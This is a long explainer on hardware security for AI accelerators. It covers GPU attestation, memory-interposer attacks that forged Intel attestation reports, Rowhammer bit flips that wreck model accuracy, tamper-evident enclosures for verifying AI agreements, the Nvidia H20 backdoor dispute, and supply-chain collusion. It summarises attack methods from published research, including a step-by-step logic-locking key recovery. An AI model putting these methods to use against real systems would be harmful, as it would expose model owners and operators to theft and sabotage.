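Attestation is an essential part of confidential computing, which aims to protect a customer's data even from the owner of the server. The processor works on unencrypted data in a protected area and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. An Nvidia GPU can provide this protection only with a server processor that has Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect the whole virtual machine running the customer's software.

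Nvidia leaves many details of its system undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out how it operates on the H100 by intercepting messages between the software and the GPU and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

During manufacture, each GPU receives its own secret key, burned permanently into fuses on the die. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware and then runs it. The GPU also hashes the firmware and combines the hash with the fused secret to derive a second key, which will sign the attestation report. Different firmware would produce a different signing key.

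The customer's virtual machine then verifies the GPU. It checks a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. If the chain is valid, the virtual machine requests the signed report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares the measurements it contains with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

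The server's processor produces a separate report about the virtual machine, signed with a key that traces back to Intel or AMD. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a remote service can check both reports before the customer sends any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. In NVIDIA's tests with a large language model, the protection reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 per cent.

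### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that whoever signed the report had the right key. Nvidia's post says that the fused key is never exposed to software, firmware or the server, but doesn't explain whether the chip generates the key itself or a machine in the factory writes it. If a machine writes it, a factory or OSAT employee with a copy of the key could use any hardware to imitate a genuine accelerator and pass all the customer's checks. Someone who could get Nvidia's certificate system to accept a false key could do the same.

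The key must also stay secret after the chip leaves the factory, which depends on the package. Rahman and colleagues read an FPGA's encryption keys through the back of the die. Nobody has publicly done this to an Nvidia GPU's identity key, but the FPGA result is a reason not to rule it out.

The measurements cover firmware and settings, and can also reveal some changes to the hardware. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty HBM by permanently switching off the bad channel with a fuse. Nvidia warns in an advisory that this changes the measurements and can make attestation fail with some driver versions. But a substituted memory stack whose channels all work would not change the measurements this way, and a Trojan in the circuits that take the measurements could supply the expected values.

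Most of these checks depend on the manufacturer, which issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, acknowledges that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

### A circuit board between processor and memory

A server's main memory comes on modules that plug into sockets. In all three studies, the researchers put a small circuit board between a module and its socket to read or redirect the traffic. They call this board an interposer, but it is a different component from the interposer inside a chip package.

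The processor encrypts the traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, for example, an observer sees only two patterns and needs to learn only once which is which. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that WireTap built a dictionary of these patterns and used it to recover a key that signs Intel's attestation reports.

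In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to Intel's move from personal computers to servers, when it raised the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Nvidia avoids the problem on the link between the GPU and the server's processor by changing the encryption with every message, so that repeated data looks different each time (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

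The Battering RAM attack, developed by a KU Leuven-led team, was more active. According to Intel (2025), its board made different addresses point to the same memory, which let the attackers read and change protected data.

| Study | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX; also broke AMD's SEV-SNP |
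| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and with it forged SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies other attestation keys, and with it forged SGX and TDX reports; a program's signing key on an AMD server |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The cost figure for the Battering RAM board comes from KU Leuven. Earlier research had put the cost of tapping server memory at around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues cut it by a factor of more than 100 by using second-hand equipment. They could watch only one memory channel at a time, so they changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. An attacker who owns the server could realistically do the same.

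The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. The key the team took from the AMD server belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine, not to the system that signs AMD's attestation reports. The result still shows that someone with access to the memory can obtain a customer's secrets despite AMD's encryption.

### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report to make an unprotected virtual machine look protected, and passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from a GPU. They tried this on two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

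The Nvidia report was genuine, but it described a GPU in another machine. Normally, the customer relies on the protected virtual machine to check the GPU and set up an encrypted connection to it. If the virtual machine isn't really protected, the server's owner can change the software that does this or read its keys. A well-made GPU therefore gives little security when the server's processor can be made to produce a false report about its half of the system.

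*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A customer who compared the measurements with a list of approved values would have rejected that report, but an attacker with the key could just as easily have signed plausible ones.

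Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to SC Media, neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how these processors encrypt memory. CyberInsider reports that Nvidia also acknowledged the findings.

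Nvidia's white paper, updated two months before TEE.fail was published, sets a goal of preventing interposers on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" from leaking data or code. It excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Nvidia relies on the makers of the server's processor to protect the DDR memory, and they exclude the TEE.fail attack. A customer who read only the Nvidia document could reasonably have expected more protection than the complete system provides.

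### Knowing where the computer is

The Intel and AMD position makes more sense for a bank that rents from a large cloud company. The bank has a contract with the hardware's owner, the building has guards, and the main worry is a rogue technician. The position makes much less sense when the owner is the suspected adversary, which might be the case if a government wanted proof of how someone else's accelerators were being used.

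An attestation report doesn't identify the operator of the machine, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that a remote customer can't tell where the hardware is or whether someone is relaying the evidence from another computer.

After TEE.fail, some services began to check that their machines were in approved data centres, or to accept only particular processors known to be there. This should work against an amateur with a server at home. But it requires users to trust the data centre's operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Where the hardware's owner is not trusted, an alternative would be a sealed enclosure that wipes its keys when opened.

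According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap team's recommendations included faster memory connections and encryption that doesn't always turn the same data into the same ciphertext. The encryption change seems much more promising because it would address the cause of the vulnerability. Researchers at the same universities extended their attack from DDR4 to the newer DDR5, so higher speed alone may only make the attack equipment somewhat more expensive.

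### Is memory inside the package safer?

An attacker cannot insert a circuit board between a processor and its HBM, because there is no socket. The two communicate through microbumps and fine wires inside the package, which an attacker would have to reach without stopping the chip from working. Gu and colleagues call such an attack technically difficult and likely to destroy the silicon and, like Nvidia, exclude it from the threat model.

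Nvidia decided not to encrypt the H100's HBM because it considered memory inside the package safe from common tools such as add-on interposers. Model weights and customers' data are therefore stored in the HBM unencrypted, and access rules in the GPU stop other software from reading them.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds HBM encryption, but its researchers could not test a B100 in this mode because no cloud company offered one. *CloakLM* (2026) states that neither Hopper nor Blackwell encrypts HBM. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) support *CloakLM*, but only indirectly. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory outside the package, encrypts the traffic to that memory, and make no such statement about the B200, which uses HBM. Nvidia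 probably encrypts memory that an attacker can easily reach, but not HBM.

*CloakLM* attributes the lack of encryption to the delay it would add to every memory access, which the paper considers prohibitive. This may be too pessimistic. A fast AES circuit can process 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 32 gigabytes per second at 2 gigahertz. AMD would need about 780 of these circuits, or 65 for each memory stack, to keep up with the MI455X's memory bandwidth of roughly 25 terabytes per second. A large accelerator could probably accommodate the space and power they would need. The RTX PRO 6000 shows that Nvidia is willing to encrypt a GPU's memory traffic where it sees a need.

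Security claims about newer products are broader but vaguer. The summary of security features in AMD's MI455X brochure lists memory encryption but doesn't specify which memory. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system encrypts every bus, but it is unclear whether this includes the bus between the processor and HBM.

| Accelerator | Traffic to HBM | Links to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|
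| Nvidia H100 | Not encrypted | Not encrypted in eight-GPU mode |
| Nvidia B200 | Sources disagree; probably not encrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unclear | Encrypted |
| AMD MI455X | Unclear | Encrypted |

The last column matters because these links leave the package. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attacker could read the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs. The answer was yes, with the caveat that suitable equipment may be hard to find and that connecting it might disturb the signals. The reply also described the design as a deliberate trade-off between performance and security.

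Keeping memory in the package protects it much better from the accelerator's owner than from a supplier. A malicious base die in an HBM stack already sits where the researchers had to insert their board. Deterministic encryption would help, but the die could still look for repeated ciphertext. Weights would be fairly hard to recover this way, because one 16-byte block might hold 16 weights and have an enormous number of possible values. Keys and other small, frequently used values would be at greater risk.

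### Four kinds of harm to a model

An attacker might want to forge reports about a model, steal its weights, make it give wrong answers or switch it off. These attacks require different capabilities, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The evidence is strongest for forged reports, which researchers have produced on commercial servers with up-to-date protection. Such reports could have deceived a buyer who wanted to know whether an accelerator was in a particular machine or which software it was running. Tampering inside the accelerator's package could have a similar effect if it exposed the fused key, but this has not been demonstrated.

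An attacker who forges a report could use it to steal model weights. A customer who believes that the virtual machine is protected will send it the key to the model, and the attacker can then decrypt the weights without tapping the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Encryption has made that much harder, but Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands while leaving most of the accompanying details readable. Nobody appears to have copied a model from a working accelerator by tapping the wires of its HBM.

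A very small change can cause wrong answers. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, used an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. On an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about what random guessing among 1,000 categories would achieve.

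Changing one bit can do so much damage because a 16-bit floating-point number has an exponent that sets its size. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value can dominate the network's other calculations. Many language models now use 8-bit weights, and in a common 8-bit format the same change multiplies a weight by only 256, so the Toronto result may not apply to the latest models.

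In this experiment, software caused the error on genuine hardware, so the result shows how fragile a model can be but isn't evidence of package tampering. Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory against Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* (2026) has since produced up to 23,500 times as many flipped bits as earlier GPU attacks and shown that error correction is not a secure defence. Both studies attacked GDDR, the memory used outside the package on graphics cards, so they don't establish how easily the same methods would work on HBM.

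A malicious memory stack could return any value, so it would not need Rowhammer. The customer would notice a sudden fall to 0.1 per cent accuracy almost immediately, so a careful attacker would probably change the answers only for certain inputs. However, the stack handles only numbers, and its designer would need a way to recognise those inputs from the numbers without knowing which model the customer would run. This looks much harder than ruining the model, and no one has publicly demonstrated it in an AI accelerator.

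The evidence for failure on command is weaker still. The narrowed power wire in the PAINE simulation would fail after a period of use, not when someone sent a signal. A Trojan could in principle wait for a particular value in memory and then stop the chip, and attestation would not detect it if the firmware and settings looked normal. Confidential computing does not protect against this, because neither Nvidia nor the makers of server processors promise that a machine will keep running, and its owner can always cut the power. A hidden off switch would mainly be useful to a supplier or government that had no other access to the data centre.

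## Sealed enclosures for AI chips

Attestation can't be trusted if a server's owner can tap its wiring and steal the keys that sign the reports. One response is to put the AI chip in a box that the owner can't open unnoticed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a box as part of a design called flexHEG. The box would hold the AI chip, all its memory and a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing and signs statements about it.

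Companies already sell sealed enclosures for small cryptographic devices. But as of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of one around a working AI accelerator, and a government could probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

### Proving a claim to a rival

A government that worries about advanced AI may still refuse to restrict its own developers if it can't tell whether its rivals are restricting theirs. Foreign inspectors could examine the code and training data, but they would learn valuable secrets, and there is no third party that every major power trusts. With flexHEG, the hardware would inspect the code and data and release only the conclusion.

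Suppose two countries agree to limit the number of operations used to train any one model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that go into an intermediate result and sends a signed receipt with the data. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model, and the developer has to reveal only that this total is below the limit. The owner also has to account for the rest of the cluster's capacity to rule out a second, secret training run.

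In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour a layout in which all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor. This processor could then recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. They suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or roughly half a per cent of the chip's total computing power.

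The guarantee processor also has to encrypt any data that leaves the enclosure, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of 3 per cent of its computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent.

According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), flexHEG would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Less than a year later, Petrie and colleagues had given up on this for the first versions. They concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in an untried enclosure, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and know where the chips were.

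### Three kinds of enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see whether someone has opened it, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras for the same purpose. These enclosures suit cases where the owner would rather obey the rules than be caught breaking them. Checking a seal doesn't destroy the accelerator, so inspectors can examine far larger samples than they can with an electron microscope. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but think it would be hard to open a large share of a data centre's enclosures unnoticed.

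A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect a breach and usually responds by wiping the secret keys. This is enough for a device whose only valuable contents are keys, but an accelerator without its keys can still train a model, although it can't sign statements about the work. To enforce a rule even after the owner has openly stopped following it, the enclosure must also disable the chip.

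Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to permanently disable a chip in a sealed enclosure. A capacitor inside the enclosure could send a destructive voltage through the chip, which might work with existing accelerators. New chips could include large numbers of tiny one-time switches that permanently stop the chip from working. A more experimental idea is a thin layer of reactive material that burns the circuits.

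In the third kind, the enclosure is itself a physical unclonable function (PUF). *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes walls that contain a mesh of electrodes, whose capacitance varies slightly from one enclosure to the next. A circuit measures these variations at startup and derives a key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key.

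| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a breach | Damage an inspector can see | Wiped keys or a disabled chip | Loss of the key |
| Power needed while switched off | None | Battery | None |
| Main practical burden | Regular inspections | False alarms and battery upkeep | Keeping the measurements stable for years |
| Most useful for | Checking past use | Enforcing rules on future use | Protecting keys in storage and transit |

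Deriving a PUF key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack on a running chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests combining the last two designs. Once the circuit has derived the key, it would switch to monitoring the mesh and delete the key if anything changed.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device. Someone who wants to steal one model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, but a government that wants to train a large model in secret might have to open thousands. If each cost $100,000 to defeat, defeating 5,000 would cost $500 million, and making or smuggling unsealed chips might be cheaper.

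### Sensors, batteries and false alarms

Most active enclosures measure the resistance or capacitance of a fine conductor that runs back and forth through the walls. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method, in which antennas inside a metal case detect foreign objects by measuring changes in how radio waves travel between them. The method needs no special walls, so engineers could add it to existing equipment and reset it after a repair.

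Researchers have tested the radio method on an entire 19-inch server, the standard width for data centre racks. Moving fans complicate detection because they also change the pattern. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, a 2025 follow-up, researchers added a surface with electronically adjustable reflections. Tuning it made detection more sensitive and more robust. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the original prototype's detection tests used only metal probes.

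A PUF enclosure has similarly conflicting requirements, because it must detect small changes caused by an attack and tolerate changes caused by its surroundings. Accelerators make this harder because they heat up and cool down as their workload changes.

Even rare false alarms add up in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once in 100 years, 100,000 of them would produce about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the owner would lose $30 million a year, or 1 per cent of what the accelerators cost. A saboteur could also destroy hardware just by setting off the alarm. Wiping the keys instead would be far cheaper, but each alarm could still interrupt a training run.

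Active sensors need power even when the accelerator is unplugged, such as in a warehouse or on a ship. A battery can supply it, but the designer has to decide how the enclosure responds when the battery runs out. Treating a dead battery as an attack is safer, but it could permanently disable the accelerators in a delayed shipment. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the chips throughout transport, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated. A PUF enclosure avoids the problem because the key doesn't exist while the power is off.

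### Getting heat out and technicians in

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, carrying that heat out of the enclosure takes about 100 litres of air per second but only about 0.03 litres of water, so liquid cooling needs much smaller openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure. An enclosure could also fit between the chip and its cooler, but this would create the same heat problem as AMD's protective die.

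Repairs may be a bigger obstacle than heat. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to develop because racks have standard dimensions, but it contains more parts that can fail. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a year without a failure. To have 72 working after three years, the owner would need about 12 spares on average, or 17 per cent more accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, perhaps 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with high-level support.

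Smaller enclosures waste less hardware when something breaks, because a technician can replace one sealed accelerator and leave the rest alone. But engineers would have to tailor each design to a particular accelerator. If technicians are allowed to open an enclosure for repairs, somebody has to supervise them and reseal it afterwards.

### Enclosures already on sale

The closest precedent is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which store and use keys for banks and governments. It has four security levels. For physical protection, Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, Level 3 requires a response when someone opens a cover, and Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets inside.

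Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified to Level 4 in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. One is a complete server, which the latter company's partner HashiCorp calls the first "cloud-ready" server with this certification (*Private Machines* product page). So a sealed enclosure can protect more than a small plug-in card. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips.

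Nobody has publicly broken the four devices, although researchers did break an older IBM model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware security expert who said that researchers had defeated every security module they could obtain. The lack of public attacks on the Level 4 devices may partly reflect how little their makers reveal about them. That secrecy would be unacceptable in flexHEG, because rival governments would need to examine the design before relying on it.

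Enclosures for AI accelerators are at a much earlier stage. In a recruitment post, jonathan h wrote that the start-up TamperSec was developing enclosures that would prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The claim came from the company itself, which was still hiring people to design the product. Petrie and Aarne mention a working flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power use and isn't an enclosure.

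In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting tamper-evident methods would take only 2 to 10 person-years. These estimates could still be right, since nobody seems to have funded a full-scale attempt. But Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which they set because of the data centres planned for this decade, now looks unachievable.

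### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips can be relied on to check themselves, and call the security problems "severe, unsolved". Chip companies have strong incentives to put performance before security, and a rival government may not trust the factory. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

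One proposal would monitor AI chips with separate devices. Network taps would copy a random sample of the traffic between chips, and power meters would show how heavily the chips were being used. A "trusted cluster", guarded by both sides, would rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Engineers could design these devices for security without slowing down the accelerator, and replace them if they proved faulty.

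This objection applies only partly to flexHEG, which Baker and colleagues group with the network taps because its guarantee processor can be a separate device. Their criticism applies most to versions that put the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die. Petrie and Aarne think such versions would offer the best security, but estimate that they would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development.

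Separate devices also need protection against tampering, and Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident enclosures for them. A power meter should be much easier to seal than an accelerator because it produces very little heat and a technician can replace it without discarding the accelerator.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a whole data centre from its edge. A device hashes all data entering or leaving through the cables, and the owner stores the original data. Inspectors later pick hashes at random and ask the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the owner declared. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

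Optical splitters let each side observe the other's equipment, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because hidden Trojans and substituted dies make it hard to establish that trust. They have published a design and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it wouldn't directly prevent the computation. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure there are no other connections.

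Supporters of sealed chips can reply that outside measurements are imprecise. If power meters left 2 per cent of a 100,000-accelerator cluster unexplained, the owner could use 2,000 accelerators in secret. Baker and colleagues accept that their approach works best when a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter, and that this condition is less likely to hold as developers learn to train models with less computing power. A sealed chip that enforces rules would also keep enforcing them if its owner moved it to an undeclared site. Cryptographic proofs that need no special hardware are another alternative, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

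Monitored sites seem the better choice for an agreement that had to start soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), owners must switch off any chips whose compliance can't be verified with the available methods, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that the chips stay off. Sealed accelerators could be added later, once someone has shown that they work.

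### Who could switch the chips off

A system that can stop a prohibited training run could also stop a legitimate one. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting government agencies listen in. Objections to the surveillance and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. Buyers of AI chips have similar worries today, as China's questions about Nvidia's H20 showed.

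Petrie and colleagues propose two main safeguards. The circuits that respond to tampering would be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Any change to the rules would need approval from several governments.

These safeguards don't remove the risk. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could stop working unless they regularly install an approved update, perhaps every three months. Whoever can withhold the update can then shut down a cluster without using the tamper response. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a bad rule but easier to block an update. If four out of five governments had to sign, any two could stop every chip by refusing.

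A version that only verifies claims would avoid this danger because it could not block a computation, but it would also remove much of the reason for disabling a chip after tampering. That trade-off seems reasonable for a first agreement between rivals.

The guarantee processor could also become a weakness because it handles the accelerator's most sensitive data. If every accelerator used the same design, one flaw could expose them all. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer, but they acknowledge that this might increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues add that any agency with access to so much information, or control over so many chips, would become a target for attackers.

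### What was inside when the box closed

A sealed enclosure does not protect against tampering that occurred before sealing. If a memory stack already contained a Trojan, the enclosure would protect the Trojan along with everything else, as AMD's protective die would. A guarantee processor altered before sealing would be worse, because it could sign false statements that looked valid.

Petrie and colleagues therefore want all parties to monitor the production of enclosures and guarantee processors. They also suggest taking apart samples of existing components and comparing them with their design documents. The accelerator needs somewhat less trust if all its traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor. But a Trojan in the accelerator might still return false data when the guarantee processor reads its memory.

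Adding enclosures to existing accelerators makes the problem harder. By then the chips may have spent years with the owner, whom the enclosure is supposed to constrain. Inspectors would have to examine the accelerators before they are sealed, because opening a tamper-responsive enclosure later could wipe the keys or destroy the chip. They would also have to watch the sealing or trust whoever did it.

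## Checking how an AI chip was made and assembled

A sealed enclosure can't undo earlier tampering, so somebody has to check how the chip inside was produced. Suspicious governments and chip companies have no agreed way to do this. Such a check might have helped settle a public dispute between China and Nvidia in 2025.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China, reducing its performance to satisfy US export controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents.

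In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator gave two reasons for concern: US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". Both could be true even if the H20 had no hidden functions. The statement contained no technical evidence about the chip.

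Nvidia denied the allegation, also without technical evidence. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a secret control in a chip would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It recommends "independent validation" as part of good security but presents no test results and names nobody who had examined the H20. Within days of the summons, a senior US official described discussions about "software or physical changes" that could help track chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). This gave China a good reason to worry about later chips, though it was not evidence against the H20.

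Chinese authorities then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases of the more powerful H200. In November, the Russian news site CNews reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief announced the end of H200 sales to China, according to Dobler (2026) in *Nvidia verkauft keine H200-Chips mehr in China*.

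A technical report that found no problems might not have changed this. Analysts told Feng that China remained focused on technological self-sufficiency, which gives it a reason to limit imports of even a safe chip. But a credible examination would have made it easier to tell a security concern from a trade policy.

Such an examination would have had to show that the H20's design contained no hidden function, that its dies matched the design, and that the package held only the approved parts. It would also have had to cover firmware, because Nvidia could use a signed update to add a shutdown command to a chip made without one. Chinese laboratories could buy H20s and take them apart, but they didn't have the layout to compare them with. Nvidia was very unlikely to give its most valuable designs to a government that was supporting its competitors.

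### Matching the checks to the danger

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) proposes a way to make such checks possible between rivals. Its threat model covers design through manufacturing, and it concludes that no existing countermeasure is sufficient by itself. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral organisations would do the verification, and methods for sharing data privately would help companies keep their secrets.

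The conclusion about combining countermeasures is convincing, but additional countermeasures help only if they fail for different reasons. For example, having ten laboratories compare a die with the same corrupted file is little better than having one do it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also matches the checks to the danger. Its guidance on FPGAs in military systems, which it began publishing in 2022, sets three levels of assurance according to how much harm a compromised chip could do. Rambus, which sells security circuits, describes guidance on application-specific chips that follows the same principle. That guidance covers licensed design blocks, design software and test plans, as well as who can see or change a design.

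In an accelerator package, the die that holds the root of trust and the base dies of the memory stacks should probably get the strictest checks. The root of trust could sign false statements if compromised, and all the model's weights pass through the base dies. Inspectors could examine these dies before assembly, watch the assembler mount them and record which dies went into which package. Ordinary wiring layers might need only X-ray inspection and sampling.

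A tiered system has to keep its tiers separate, though, because an attacker could tamper with a lightly checked part and then get it installed in an important system. Buyers also put chips to more important uses than they first planned. An accelerator sold for video games or office software might later run a military model, when it is too late to observe its assembly.

No neutral authority seems able to do this work for AI chips today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Hardware AI Governance Lab, whose members include Ilhan, planned to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026. The lab intends to develop designs and prototypes that could eventually give a verifier something to check.

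### When suppliers work together

Most of the attacks considered so far involve one dishonest company. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Maryland examine what happens when people at different stages cooperate.

They rate each combination of attackers from 0 to 10. For Trojans, the designer, the integrator (who combines blocks from different sources into one chip) and the manufacturer together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They consider designers the most dangerous because a designer knows which inputs are rare enough to make a good trigger. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where it is easier to find.

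In the combination that scores 8, a designer hides a trigger in a licensed block that compresses data. The integrator gives the block unneeded access to the memory controller and approves the security review. An honest foundry then manufactures the design it receives. Because every die matches its design file, even inspectors who watched the factory constantly would see nothing wrong. Someone independent has to review the design to catch the designer and integrator.

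The scores only rank the threats, as Rekhi and colleagues point out, so an 8 is not necessarily a third worse than a 6. Shared knowledge seems a better reason to fear collusion than their argument that more conspirators insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes detection. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding each Trojan, going from one Trojan to three raises the chance that at least one escapes from 10 to 27 per cent. But it also raises the chance that inspectors find at least one from 90 to 99.9 per cent, and a single discovery could expose the whole conspiracy.

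Their second example shows how combining knowledge helps. In logic locking, a designer adds gates controlled by a secret key, and the chip works properly only after someone loads the key. The foundry never receives the key, so any surplus dies it makes should be useless. But suppose the foundry cooperates with a customer who has a working, unlocked chip:

1. The foundry supplies the locked circuit, and software finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs.
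2. The customer feeds that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The software discards every key that would have given a different output, then looks for another input that separates the remaining keys.

If each test eliminated half the remaining keys, finding a 128-bit key would take 128 tests instead of up to 2¹²⁸ guesses. The method normally needs access to the chip's internal registers through its test circuits, and designers have developed locks for which each test eliminates very few keys. Even so, the foundry can supply the circuit and the customer can supply a working chip, both of which the method requires.

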